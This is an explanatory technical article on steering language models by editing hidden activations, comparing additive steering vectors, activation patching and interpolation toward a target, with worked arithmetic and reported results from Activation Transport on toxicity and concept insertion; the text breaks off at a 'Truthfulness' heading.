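# Steering language models by interpolating hidden activations toward a target representation

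## Hidden activations, steering vectors and activation replacement

Activation steering changes what a language model writes by editing its activations, the numbers it computes as it runs. Two more familiar methods are fine-tuning, which changes the weights learned in training, and prompting, which changes the input text. Steering leaves the weights and the prompt unchanged. Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Activations*, class it as a third kind of adaptation, local and easy to undo, since the model returns to its original behaviour as soon as the editing stops.

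Interpolation steers a language model by moving its internal state part of the way toward a chosen target. It falls between the two older techniques of adding one fixed vector to that state, as most steering methods do, and replacing an activation outright.

### The residual stream

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. One version of Meta's Llama 3.1, for example, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026, *PatchLens*). The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer has two parts. The attention part brings in information from the vectors of earlier tokens, never later ones. The feed-forward part (often called the "MLP", for multilayer perceptron) processes each token's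 vector separately.

Neither part overwrites the vector. Each computes a new vector of the same length and adds it on, so that the state of one token after layer ℓ is, in the notation of *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) slightly simplified:

h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + attention output + feed-forward output

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running vector the residual stream. At any depth, it is the token's starting vector plus everything the layers so far have added. It has hundreds of numbers in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. The vector for one token at one layer is a hidden activation, written h.

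After the last layer, the model converts the vector into a score for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities for the next token. It generates a paragraph by appending the chosen token to the text and repeating the process.

The additive design makes steering practical. Elhage and colleagues point out that information in the residual stream persists unless a later layer deletes it, so an edit at layer 15 is still present at layer 16 and beyond. Attention can also carry the edit's effects to later tokens.

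### How code reaches an activation

Editing activations takes a few lines of code. PyTorch, a standard software library for neural networks, lets a programmer attach a function called a hook to any component of a model. When a run reaches that component, the hook changes the current activations and the run continues with the new values. Removing the hook restores the model exactly. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) gives an example for Llama-3.1-8B with the prompt "The truth is the". The hook sets three activations inside layer 16 to 10 at the last token to try to change the continuation from "truth" to "lie".

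These methods require access to the model's internals, but commercial services generally take in and return text without exposing the activations. Steering research therefore relies mostly on models whose weights anyone can download. Researchers run these models themselves or use a shared service such as NDIF, which Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues built.

### Adding a vector

In 2023 a method called Activation Addition set the pattern for much of what followed. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*, start from two short prompts that differ in the property they care about, for instance "Love" and "Hate". They pad the prompts to the same number of tokens, run the model on each, record the activations at one layer, and subtract the second set from the first. The difference is the steering vector v. When a user's prompt comes in, code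 adds a multiple of v to the prompt's activations at the same layer and lets the run continue:

h' = h + cv

The coefficient c sets the strength, and a negative c pushes toward "Hate". Turner and colleagues choose c and the layer by trying several values of each.

A steering vector made from a single pair of prompts is noisy. "Love" and "Hate" differ in spelling and in the words they usually appear with, as well as in meaning, and subtracting their activations captures all of these differences. Contrastive Activation Addition reduces the noise by averaging over hundreds of pairs (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023, *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*). Each pair is made from one multiple-choice question, such as whether the model consents to being changed so that it speaks in more slang. The first copy of the question ends with the letter of the answer that shows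 the behaviour under study, and the second ends with the letter of the opposite answer. The steering vector is the average, over all pairs, of the activation at the first letter minus the activation at the second. Because the two copies differ only in the letter, most of what is unrelated to the behaviour cancels out. At run time, the method adds the vector at every token after the user's prompt.

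The texts do not have to come in matched pairs. In the general form, difference of means, a researcher collects one set of texts that show a concept and another set that do not, and takes

v = (mean activation on the first set) − (mean activation on the second set)

Some behaviors have no obvious opposite to use as the second set. In *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) wanted a vector for backtracking, the habit of dropping one line of reasoning and trying another, so they used the full dataset, including backtracking, as the second set.

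Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues (2023) explain the reason for subtracting a mean in *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring*. A model's activations share a large common offset from zero, whatever the text is about. An activation from a fantasy story, for example, is roughly the sum of some amount of a "fantasy" vector, the common offset, and noise particular to that story. Averaging over many such stories removes the noise but leaves the offset, which can be removed by subtracting the mean activation over ordinary text.

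The mean of a set of activations is a point in activation space. The difference between two means has the same number of entries, but it is a displacement, with a direction and a size but no location. Additive steering needs a displacement to add to the hidden activation, whereas interpolation needs a target point to move the activation toward.

The vector cv also does not depend on h, so an activation that already strongly represents the behaviour is shifted by the same amount as one that does not represent it at all. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) counts this among the major limitations of Contrastive Activation Addition, since the method ignores how much of the behaviour the model already shows in a given context.

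### Concepts as directions

Additive steering relies on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a network represents features of its input as directions in activation space. If "loving" is a direction, then adding a vector in that direction should make any text more loving, whatever the starting activation. In the usual example, adding a gender vector to the word vector for "king" gives a vector close to the one for "queen".

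*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) separates a strong form of the hypothesis, that all features are directions, from a weak form, that some are. Known counterexamples show that the strong form is false. For example, some language models represent the days of the week in a circle, so no single direction can represent "one day later" for every day. The weak form is hard to refute and hard to rely on, because evidence about one feature in one model does not carry over to other features or models. Lee and colleagues add that the best-known theoretical results cover only a model's last layer, while steering usually takes place in the middle layers.

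Ostermann and colleagues defend steering on the more modest basis that the structure only has to be approximately linear, and stable enough for interventions to have predictable effects. It seems right to treat the hypothesis this way, as a working assumption to check case by case. Even *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025), which builds a mathematical model on the hypothesis, acknowledges that nobody knows precisely why steering works.

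### Replacing an activation

Activation patching overwrites an activation with one saved from another run. Researchers mostly use it to find out which parts of a model matter for a given behaviour, rather than to control the model. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, set out the procedure with two prompts that differ in one fact, "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in":

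1. Run the model on the Louvre prompt and save its activations.
2. Run it on the Colosseum prompt, but at one chosen place overwrite the activation with the saved one.
3. Compare the output with that of an ordinary Colosseum run, and see whether the probability has shifted from "Rome" toward "Paris".
4. Repeat for other layers and components.

If the answer changes, the replaced activation carried information that distinguishes the two landmarks. What the test can detect depends on the source prompt. If the source is an Italian sentence about the Colosseum, the language changes but the landmark doesn't, so the test locates where the model represents language. Other names for patching include interchange intervention, resample ablation and causal tracing. Plain ablation is a cruder method that overwrites the activation with zeros.

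Full replacement gives only coarse control, because it swaps everything in the original vector for everything the model encoded about the source text at that point. This hardly matters when the two texts are nearly identical sentences, but it matters a great deal when the original is a user's question and the source is unrelated text, because the information the original vector held about the question is lost.

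### Moving part of the way

Interpolation covers the range between leaving an activation alone and replacing it. With h for the original activation, t for the target representation and α for the interpolation weight, the steered activation is

h' = (1 − α)h + αt

Setting α = 0 leaves the activation h unchanged, and setting α = 1 replaces it with the target t, which is activation patching if t comes from another run. For values in between, each entry of h moves a fraction α of the way toward the corresponding entry of t. For example, if an entry is 2 in h and 6 in t, α = 0.25 moves it to 3.

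Maraia, Valentino and colleagues (2026), in *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models*, use this same rule, which they call activation blending. Language models often accept invalid arguments whose conclusions sound right, such as "All flowers need water. Roses need water. Therefore, roses are flowers." The conclusion is true but doesn't follow from the premises, since the same argument with "ferns" in place of "roses" would conclude that ferns are flowers. Writing the argument with letters (all A need B, C need B, therefore C are A) leaves only its logical form to judge. The target is the activation for this letter version, and interpolation moves the activation for the original argument part of the way toward it. The letter version isn't supplied when the model is in use, so Maraia and colleagues train a small network to predict its activation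 from the original one.

A target can also be the same for every input, such as the mean activation over a set of polite letters. Alternatively, it can come from a transport map, a function that matches one whole distribution of activations to another. Notation is inconsistent across papers. Maraia and colleagues write α for the fraction of the distance moved toward the target, which other papers write as λ. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* uses α for the multiplier in additive steering, where 1 has no special meaning and larger values are normal.

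### How researchers measure the effect

A steering experiment has to establish whether the intended change happened and what else changed with it. Researchers check for the intended change by scoring the model's text. Some use a classifier, which is a smaller model trained to recognise one property, such as toxicity or positive sentiment. Others use a model judge, a general language model that follows written grading instructions. Panickssery and colleagues had GPT-4 rate answers from 1 to 10 for how much of the intended behaviour they showed. Scales from 0 to 2 are also common. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), the judge gives 2 if the concept is clearly present, 1 if it is weak or indirect and 0 if it is absent, and it grades text quality in a separate call.

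A judge's grade depends on the information it receives. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) describes the three separate judge prompts used in AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods. The fluency judge receives neither the user's instruction nor the concept, the second judge receives the instruction, and the third receives the concept. A reply that only repeats the word "wedding" might pass the concept judge but should fail the other two.

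Perplexity, the usual automatic measure of fluency, reflects how badly a model predicts a text. It is the exponential of the negative average log-probability that the model gave to each actual token. A perplexity of 20 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. Papers use the measure in two easily confused ways, and Turner and colleagues use both. In one experiment, they run the steered model over existing sentences and check whether it predicts them better or worse than it did without steering. In another, the steered model writes text and a different, unsteered model scores it. A rise signals damage in either case, but the second use has a known weakness, which is that a text that repeats one phrase endlessly is very predictable and can score well. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) cites several studies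 that found perplexity an unreliable measure of the quality of generated text.

The standard check that a steered model retains its abilities is MMLU, introduced in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020). It has 15,908 questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional medicine. Each has four options, so guessing gets about 25% right. The model receives the question followed by "Answer:", and its answer is whichever of the letters A to D it gives the highest probability. Comparing scores with steering on and off shows whether steering has affected the model's factual knowledge. Scores from different papers are not always comparable, because some papers change the test. Panickssery and colleagues, for example, sampled ten questions per subject, cut the options to two, and reported the average probability of the right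 answer instead of the share of right answers.

A steered model may still pick the right answers on MMLU but write worse prose, give more biased answers or comply more readily with harmful requests. *Does Steering Break Your Model* (2026) therefore uses MMLU as one of eight evaluators, alongside tests for social bias and unsafe replies.

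## How interpolation differs from adding a vector

Rearranging the interpolation rule h' = (1 − α)h + αt gives

h' = h + α(t − h)

In this form, interpolation resembles additive steering, h' = h + cv, since both add a vector to h. But v is the same for every activation, whereas t − h depends on how the current activation differs from the target.

### A step that depends on the gap

With a fixed target, the displacement is α(t − h), so its length is proportional to the distance from the target. At α = 0.25, an activation 20 units from the target moves 5 units, one 4 units away moves 1 unit, and one already at the target does not move.

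Engineers call this kind of correction proportional control, as in a heater that puts out more heat the colder the room gets. *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (Nguyen, Vu and colleagues, 2025) shows that steering with a difference of means is also proportional control. The gap it corrects is the one between the mean source activation and the mean target activation, whereas interpolation corrects each activation's own gap to the target.

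For α between 0 and 1, the steered activation lies on the straight line between h and t, so it moves at most the distance between them. The additive coefficient c has no such limit. Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues (2024), in *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations*, argue that this makes c harder to interpret and less reliable across models, layers and tasks. Part of the problem is that activation norms vary so much with depth and between model families that a coefficient with almost no effect at one layer can overwhelm another, as *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* points out. An interpolation weight of 0.5 moves the activation halfway to t at any layer, although the effect on the text may vary.

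*Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (Ogasawara, Oozeer et al., 2026) distinguishes "pushing" an activation in a direction from "setting" it at a chosen strength. The paper's rule sets only the position along a concept direction, but the distinction is useful for interpolation too. Setting an activation twice has the same result as setting it once, while pushing it twice moves it twice as far. Interpolation sets the activation only when α = 1. At α = 0.5, the first application covers half the distance to the target and a second covers half of what remains, for a total of 75%.

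Repetition matters because some methods steer several layers in a row; Maraia and colleagues steer five or six. If the target stayed the same and the layers in between added nothing, interpolating five times at α = 0.5 would leave about 3% of the original gap. The true figure will differ because real layers do add to the vector and Maraia and colleagues use a different target at each layer, but the effect of a moderate weight can still compound quickly.

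### Differences between activations shrink

Suppose that two inputs produce activations h₁ and h₂ and that both move toward the same target. The target cancels when one steered activation is subtracted from the other:

h₁' − h₂' = (1 − α)(h₁ − h₂)

Interpolating two activations toward the same target multiplies the difference between them by 1 − α in every direction, including directions unrelated to the concept. Adding the same vector cv to both leaves their difference unchanged.

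Later layers use these differences to tell one input from another. At α = 0.9, the difference between a question about tax and a question about gardening is a tenth of its original size. The information survives until α reaches 1, because anyone who knew t and α could reverse the arithmetic, but the later layers do not reverse it. Training fitted their weights to differences of the original size, and they now receive a much weaker signal. At α = 1 both inputs give the same vector, and the model can recover what distinguished them only from activations that the edit did not change, such as those of other tokens.

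The loss is smaller if the target varies with the input. With separate targets t₁ and t₂, the difference becomes

h₁' − h₂' = (1 − α)(h₁ − h₂) + α(t₁ − t₂)

so the second term can restore what the first removes, provided that the targets differ from each other in the same ways as the inputs.

### A worked example

In a simplified example, each activation has only two numbers, one for how polite a text is (the concept) and one for its topic (the content). Real activations do not separate concept from content this cleanly. Activation A is (2, 6) and activation B is (8, 4). The mean activation is (4, 5) over a larger set of ordinary texts and (10, 5) over a set of polite texts. The steering vector is the polite mean minus the ordinary mean, (6, 0), and the target for interpolation is the polite mean, (10, 5).

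| Edit | A | B | Gap in politeness | Gap in content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 6) | (8, 4) | 6 | 2 |
| Add (6, 0) | (8, 6) | (14, 4) | 6 | 2 |
| Add half, (3, 0) | (5, 6) | (11, 4) | 6 | 2 |
| Interpolate, α = 0.5 | (6, 5.5) | (9, 4.5) | 3 | 1 |
| Interpolate, α = 1 | (10, 5) | (10, 5) | 0 | 0 |

Adding the full vector takes B to 14, past the target's 10. Adding half of it still takes B to 11 and leaves A at only 5. Keeping B from overshooting would require a coefficient of a third or less, which would leave A at 4 or below.

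Interpolation at α = 0.5 moves A by 4 units of politeness and B by 1, and neither passes the target. It also halves their differences from the target in content, even though ordinary and polite texts have the same average content, so steering toward politeness didn't require changing it.

Adding the full difference of means moves each activation h to t + (h − source mean). Any activation that starts with more politeness than the source mean, as B does, therefore ends with more than the target. If the source activations are spread evenly around their mean, half of them overshoot.

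### When the two rules coincide

If the target is the activation itself plus a fixed vector, t = h + d, then the gap t − h is always d and the rule becomes

h' = h + αd

This is additive steering with v = d and c = α. It is the right rule when a concept shifts every activation by the same vector. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025) analyzes this ideal case, where the two activations in each pair differ by exactly that vector. Averaging the differences recovers the vector exactly, and adding it takes each activation to its true counterpart. Interpolating toward the mean of the counterparts would needlessly pull activations with different content closer together.

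A method can therefore be written as interpolation and still be addition. Rodríguez and colleagues describe a baseline called Mean-AcT, which interpolates with weight λ between h and a target equal to h plus the difference between the target and source means. This simplifies to h + λ(target mean − source mean), the formula of Contrastive Activation Addition, although the two methods estimate their means differently. Rodríguez and colleagues say Mean-AcT's steering strength is easier to interpret. Since the arithmetic is the same, that advantage can only come from the convention that λ = 1 adds the full difference of means. That setting was not always the best one. When they steered Google's Gemma2-2B to write about seven chosen concepts, Mean-AcT worked best at λ ≈ 2.5, far outside the range from 0 to 1.

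The displacement can also vary with the input without a target. *Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), which steers image generators, learns a curve through activation space and moves each activation a fixed distance along it. The same step produces different displacements on different parts of the curve. If the curve is straight, the method reduces to adding a fixed vector.

### One family of rules

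Addition and interpolation toward a fixed target are two cases of one rule. Let the target be T(h) = ωh + b, where ω is a number and b a fixed vector. Interpolating toward it gives

h' = (1 − α)h + α(ωh + b) = [1 − α(1 − ω)]h + αb

The contraction factor, in square brackets, multiplies every difference between activations. When ω = 1, it equals 1, and the rule simply adds αb. When ω = 0, it equals 1 − α, and b is a fixed target. Values in between give a partial contraction: for ω = 0.5 and α = 0.5, differences shrink to 75% of their size. If ω is greater than 1, differences grow.

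Rodríguez and colleagues classify earlier methods by applying this form to each number in the activation separately. Activation Addition and Contrastive Activation Addition have ω = 1. A 2022 method that sets selected neurons to a fixed value has ω = 0. AURA has b = 0 and reduces each neuron's activation according to how well that neuron separates toxic from non-toxic text. Their own method, Linear-AcT, fits ω and b to data.

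For ω below 1, a little algebra turns the general rule back into interpolation toward a fixed point:

h' = h + α(1 − ω)(b/(1 − ω) − h)

The fixed target is b/(1 − ω), and the effective weight is α(1 − ω). For a one-dimensional activation with ω = 0.5 and b = 5, the target is 10, and even at α = 1 the activation moves only halfway there. As ω approaches 1, the target moves toward infinity and the effective weight falls toward zero. Additive steering is the limit of this process, and it never slows down because the activation gets no closer to a target that is infinitely far away.

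### Whether interpolation is gentler

Interpolation seems gentler than adding a vector because its step is bounded. Rodríguez and colleagues argue that a constant shift can push activations outside the range they had in training. On simulated data, they show that shifting by a difference of means can badly overshoot or undershoot.

Addition affects real activations unevenly too. In *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, Aparin and Gaintseva (2026) measure the concept score, the cosine of the angle between an activation and the concept direction. The same added vector produces different scores at different tokens, because the result depends on each activation's norm and on how closely it was already aligned with the concept. To compare addition fairly with other rules, they had to search for the coefficient that gave the right score on average.

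An activation can overshoot the mean and still be within the normal range, however, because polite texts vary in how polite they are. If their politeness ranged from 5 to 15 in the example above, B's value of 14 would be normal. Interpolation at α = 1 would give every activation a politeness of exactly 10, but no real collection of texts is that uniform.

Addition is the smaller change when measured by average squared displacement. *Representation Surgery* (Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2024) considers all affine rules (multiply by a matrix, then add a vector) that bring the mean of the source activations to the mean of the target activations. Once the means match, no linear classifier can tell the two sets apart better than chance. Singh and colleagues prove that, among these rules, adding the difference of means gives the smallest average squared displacement.

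Let D be the distance between the source and target means, and let V be the total variance of the source activations, meaning their average squared distance from their own mean. Adding α times the difference of means gives an average squared displacement of α²D². Interpolating toward the target mean with weight α moves the source mean to the same place, but the average squared displacement is α²(D² + V). The extra α²V arises because interpolation also pulls the activations toward each other. If V equals D², interpolation gives twice the average squared displacement that addition does.

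A small displacement can still damage the text, or be too small to have any effect. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, tested this with prompts that demonstrate a task through examples, such as English words with their Spanish translations. They shuffled the answers so that the examples no longer showed the task, then tried to restore the right behaviour by editing the activation at the last token. The target was the activation the model produces there when the same prompt has its answers in the correct order. They judged success against the effect of inserting these activations at one layer and every layer after it.

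Inserting the target only at that layer, which is interpolation with α = 1, produced 1.4% of the benchmark effect in a Qwen model and none in a Llama model. Adding a steering vector produced 54% and 82%, respectively. But those vectors were 77 and 26 times as long as the typical gap between the original activation and its target. Interpolation with α up to 1 can't move an activation that far. When Shih and colleagues shortened the vectors to the length of the gap, adding them also had almost no effect.

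This is a hard case for interpolation, but a narrow one. Shih and colleagues chose one task and one layer for each model because additive steering worked well there. The two prompts also differed only in the order of the answers, so their activations were probably much closer to each other than to a mean taken over other texts. In a separate experiment, edits of natural size did work. Shih and colleagues trained a model to track a changing state and write it down after every move, then shifted the activation at one written state by the difference between two state means. In two versions of the task, the model continued from the altered state in 80% and 91% of cases.

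Interpolation is gentler than adding a vector in that it avoids overshooting the target, but it is worse at preserving content. With a fixed target, interpolation shrinks the differences between inputs by the same fraction that it closes the gap to the target. A weight of 0.1 preserves 90% of what distinguishes one input from another but covers only 10% of the distance. Whether this tradeoff is acceptable depends on how far the activation has to move and whether the target carries any of the content that the edit removes.

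### Targets that fit badly

Some activations already lie beyond the target, and interpolation pulls them back. If B had started at (13, 4), interpolating with α = 0.5 would have moved it to (11.5, 4.5), so steering toward politeness would have reduced politeness. This may not be rare when the target is a mean, since many polite texts are more polite than average. Addition has the opposite problem, because it would have moved B even further past the target, raising its first coordinate to 19.

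*RAPTOR* (2026) avoids both outcomes with a one-sided rule taken from an earlier method, GCAV. A probe, which is a small classifier, estimates from the activation the probability that the concept is present. The rule then adds just enough of the steering vector to reach a chosen probability, or nothing if the probability is already that high.

Another problem arises when the target is an average of dissimilar examples. *Curveball Steering* (2026) clusters the activations from a dataset on corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction, and computes a steering vector for each cluster. These vectors point in clearly different directions from the vector computed on the whole dataset.

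When examples disagree in this way, the vector used for additive steering tends to weaken. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) notes that two equally long differences pointing in opposite directions average to zero. With a target point, there is no such warning. If half the polite examples are English emails and half are Japanese, their mean lies somewhere between the two groups, possibly where no real text would produce an activation. Interpolation still pulls toward that mean as strongly as it would toward a sensible target.

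It is unclear how much this matters in practice. The same study finds that having several clusters does not explain why some behaviours are hard to steer, but it tested added vectors, not target points. One remedy is to keep the clusters separate. *IDEEA* (2026) finds the cluster nearest to the current activation and uses that cluster's steering direction. The same method could select one of several targets.

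Using one target for every token also risks contraction within a single text. The activations for "roses" and "flowers" in the same sentence move toward the same point and so toward each other. Maraia and colleagues use one target for a whole argument, predicted from the activation at its last token, but they limit the contraction by raising the weight gradually from 0 at the start of the argument to α at its end. With α = 0.5, the activation for a word halfway through moves a quarter of the way to the target.

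Their results suggest that the damage is modest at moderate weights. Perplexity rose by at most 5% at the best settings, where α was around 0.4 to 0.6, and by more than 10% only when α was about 0.8 or higher. On a multilingual version of MMLU, steering hurt factual subjects such as geography and biology more than formal logic and abstract algebra. The contraction argument predicts this difference, but the result isn't a clean test. Maraia and colleagues trained their targets to leave out content, which would probably cause some loss of factual knowledge even without the contraction.

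## Targets defined by a distribution of activations

Moving every activation toward the same point shrinks the differences between inputs. Activation Transport (AcT), which Rodríguez and colleagues developed at Apple, instead aims for a distribution, such as the activations a model produces on non-toxic sentences. It assigns each activation its own target, chosen so that the steered activations vary about as much as the target ones.

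### Matching sorted samples

Optimal transport is the mathematics of finding the function that turns one set of numbers into another with the least total movement, usually measured by squared distance. The problem is hard for long vectors, but for single numbers the solution is to sort both sets and match the smallest source value to the smallest target value, the second smallest to the second smallest, and so on. With source values 0 and 4 and target values 10 and 12, matching in order gives a total squared distance of 10² + 8² = 164, while swapping the targets gives 12² + 6² = 180.

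AcT keeps the problem easy by treating each coordinate of an activation (each number in the vector) separately. It runs the model on source and target sentences, usually a few hundred of each, and averages the coordinate over the tokens of each sentence. Then it sorts the source averages and the target averages and pairs them by rank, so the sentences don't have to come in matched pairs.

Keeping two sorted lists for every coordinate would take too much memory, so Linear-AcT fits a straight line, T(a) = ωa + β, through the matched values. Write a₍ᵢ₎ and b₍ᵢ₎ for the i-th smallest source and target values, and m_a and m_b for the two means. Least squares chooses ω and β to minimise

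Σ (b₍ᵢ₎ − ωa₍ᵢ₎ − β)²

Setting the derivative with respect to β to zero gives β = m_b − ωm_a, so the line sends the source mean to the target mean. Substituting this and setting the derivative with respect to ω to zero gives

ω = Σ (a₍ᵢ₎ − m_a)(b₍ᵢ₎ − m_b) / Σ (a₍ᵢ₎ − m_a)²

The denominator is the source variance, apart from a factor of n. A November 2024 preprint mistakenly used the target values there, and the version published at ICLR 2025 corrects this. *Steering by Influence* (Dixon, Roberts and Quinzan, 2026) also arrives at the corrected formula, covariance divided by source variance.

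The difference matters to anyone writing code from the preprint. Suppose the source values are 0, 4 and 8 and the target values are 10, 12 and 14. The correct slope is 16/32 = 0.5, with β = 10, which maps the source values exactly onto the targets. The misprinted formula gives a slope of 16/8 = 2 and maps them to 4, 12 and 20, doubling their spread instead of halving it.

The slope also equals the ratio of the target's standard deviation to the source's, multiplied by the correlation between the two sorted lists. That correlation is 1 when the distributions have the same shape. If their spreads are also equal, the slope is 1 and the map only adds m_b − m_a. Mean-AcT, the additive baseline described earlier, fixes the slope at 1 everywhere. In the example, it adds 8 to every value and produces 8, 12 and 16, which have the right mean but miss two of the three targets. In practice, the spreads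 differ. Rodríguez and colleagues measured different standard deviations for toxic and non-toxic sentences in Gemma2-2B.

### Fitting the maps in a real model

Editing one layer changes the input to the next, so maps fitted on an unedited model would be slightly wrong for later layers. AcT therefore fits the first layer's map, reruns the sentences with that map applied, fits the second layer's map to the new activations, and continues to the last layer. In the toxicity test described below, fitting the maps in order made little difference. Gemma2-2B's continuations were toxic 0.56% of the time, compared with 0.65% when all the maps were fitted at once, and this difference was smaller than the variation between runs.

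The fitted line is least reliable at the extremes, where there are few samples. When removing a concept, AcT moves a coordinate only if it lies between the smallest and largest source values seen during fitting. Rodríguez and colleagues note that the source distribution is typically narrower than the target in this setting, which makes the slope greater than 1. With a slope of 2, a value 8 above the source mean would end up 16 above the target mean. Lifting the restriction raised perplexity. AcT uses no such limit when adding a concept.

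Fitting the maps to activations averaged over each sentence's tokens is also a compromise, because at run time the maps act on individual tokens, whose activations vary more. Fitting to each sentence's last token instead cut toxicity further, from 0.70% to 0.47%, but lowered MMLU accuracy from 51.9% to 48.5%.

Storing the maps (ω and β) for 52 sites in Gemma2-2B takes 0.91 megabytes. If the strength is fixed and there is no range restriction, a programmer can fold the maps into the model's weights, so that steering adds no computation.

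### Interpolating between distributions

To apply only part of the map, AcT uses a rule that the mathematician Robert McCann described in 1997:

T(a, λ) = (1 − λ)a + λT(a)

This is the interpolation rule with α written as λ and the target computed from the activation itself. In the example above, λ = 0.5 sends 0, 4 and 8 to 5, 8 and 11. The mean of the new values is halfway between the source and target means, and the gap between neighboring values is 3, halfway between the source gap of 4 and the target gap of 2. Pooling half of the source samples with half of the target samples would give the same mean, but the pool would contain only source and target values, with none in between.

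At λ = 1 the steered values should follow the target distribution, so λ = 1 has a definite meaning before anyone looks at the model's output. Rodríguez and colleagues argue that this removes the need to search for a good steering strength.

### Toxicity

Their main baseline is ITI-C, a version of Inference-Time Intervention. It trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations, then adds the vector perpendicular to the classifier's boundary, scaled by a coefficient λ.

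For the toxicity test, Rodríguez and colleagues gave each model 1,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentence openings that tend to draw toxic continuations, and used a classifier to label the output. They tested each method at several strengths and on several kinds of layer. The table gives each method's lowest toxicity among settings that raised perplexity on Wikipedia text by less than 1 point, averaged over five runs.

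| Model | Method | Where it edits | λ | Toxic | Wikipedia perplexity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | None | – | – | 4.17% | 13.98 | 53.1% |
| | ITI-C | Attention | 8 | 0.74% | 14.90 | 52.6% |
| | Mean-AcT | Layer norms | 1 | 0.54% | 14.21 | 51.6% |
| | Linear-AcT | Layer norms | 1 | 0.56% | 14.79 | 51.3% |
| Llama3-8B | None | – | – | 5.80% | 9.06 | 65.3% |
| | ITI-C | Attention | 3 | 1.60% | 9.48 | 64.7% |
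| | Mean-AcT | Attention | 1 | 1.38% | 9.56 | 64.7% |
| | Linear-AcT | Attention | 1 | 1.35% | 9.56 | 64.5% |

Linear-AcT cut toxicity 7.5-fold on Gemma2-2B and 4.3-fold on Llama3-8B, compared with 5.6-fold and 3.6-fold for ITI-C. On Gemma2-2B, the difference between the methods is only about two toxic continuations in a thousand, roughly the size of the variation between runs. Linear-AcT also reduced that model's general ability more, lowering its MMLU score by 1.8 points, compared with 0.5 for ITI-C. Text generated with Linear-AcT was less predictable too, with perplexity measured by Mistral-7B rising from 6.68 to 7.99, compared with 7.44 for ITI-C.

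However large the advantage over ITI-C is, interpolation can't fully explain it, because Mean-AcT is additive and did just as well. The methods also differed in where they edited the model. On Gemma2-2B, the AcT methods worked best at layer norms, which rescale the output of the attention and feed-forward parts before it joins the residual stream. ITI-C worked best at the attention output and did poorly at the layer norms, where toxicity stayed at 3.08%. When all three methods edited the attention output, the order reversed, with toxicity at 0.74% for ITI-C, 0.90% for Linear-AcT and 1.06% for Mean-AcT, although ITI-C raised Wikipedia perplexity more. On Llama3-8B, where all three edited the attention output, the AcT methods were slightly ahead. Mean-AcT also differs from ITI-C in its layer-by-layer fitting and the source of its added vector.

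Matching the spread may help keep the text varied. Self-BLEU measures how much a set of texts repeats the same word sequences, so a lower score means more variety. It was 0.130 for unsteered Gemma2-2B, 0.134 with Linear-AcT, 0.140 with Mean-AcT and 0.144 with ITI-C. These differences are small but in the direction expected from theory, and the one between Linear-AcT and Mean-AcT is larger than the variation between runs.

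AcT's clearest practical advantage is that λ is easier to choose. A value of 1 worked for AcT on both models, while ITI-C needed 8 on one and 3 on the other. But when AcT edited Llama3-8B's feed-forward outputs, it needed a λ of 0.8 or 0.9 to stay within the perplexity limit, and the model's MMLU score still fell by 3 to 5 points.

Dixon and colleagues later ran Linear-AcT at λ = 1 on a related pair of models, also using RealToxicityPrompts and a toxicity classifier. Toxicity fell from 3.3% to 0.5% on Gemma-2-2B, close to the original result, but only from 3.6% to 1.9% on Llama-3.2-3B.

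### Adding concepts

Adding a concept is a sharper test of whether λ = 1 is meaningful, because an edit fails visibly if it is too weak or too strong. Rodríguez and colleagues used seven concepts, including football, clouds and churches. For each, they fitted maps from 700 sentences about other things to 700 sentences containing the concept. They then steered Gemma2-2B at various strengths, generated 500 sentences per setting, and used Llama3-8B-instruct to judge whether each sentence contained the concept.

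With Linear-AcT, concept presence peaked near λ = 1, at a median of 87%, with reasonably fluent text (perplexity 8.5). Above that λ, both concept presence and fluency fell. Mean-AcT peaked near λ = 2.5. ITI-C matched Linear-AcT's concept presence and fluency at about λ = 5, which wasn't its best setting for toxicity. At λ = 10, its text about football still made sense, but its text about clouds broke down into repeated fragments.

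This is better evidence than the toxicity results because Linear-AcT and Mean-AcT differed only in the slope. They edited the same layers, used the same sentences and averaging, and were fitted in the same order. At λ = 1, both send the source mean to the target mean. Fitting the slope brought the best strength from 2.5 to about 1, the value expected from the theory. Linear-AcT's advantage over ITI-C here was a predictable setting, since ITI-C produced equally good text once someone had found the right coefficient.

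The evidence covers one small model, however. Dixon and colleagues repeated the test with the same seven concepts at λ = 1, steering every layer. The judge found the concept in 71% of texts from Gemma-2-2B but only 25% of those from Llama-3.2-3B, and MMLU accuracy fell by 8 points for Gemma and 13 for Llama. They reported no other values of λ, so a different one might have worked better on the Llama model.

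### Truthfulness

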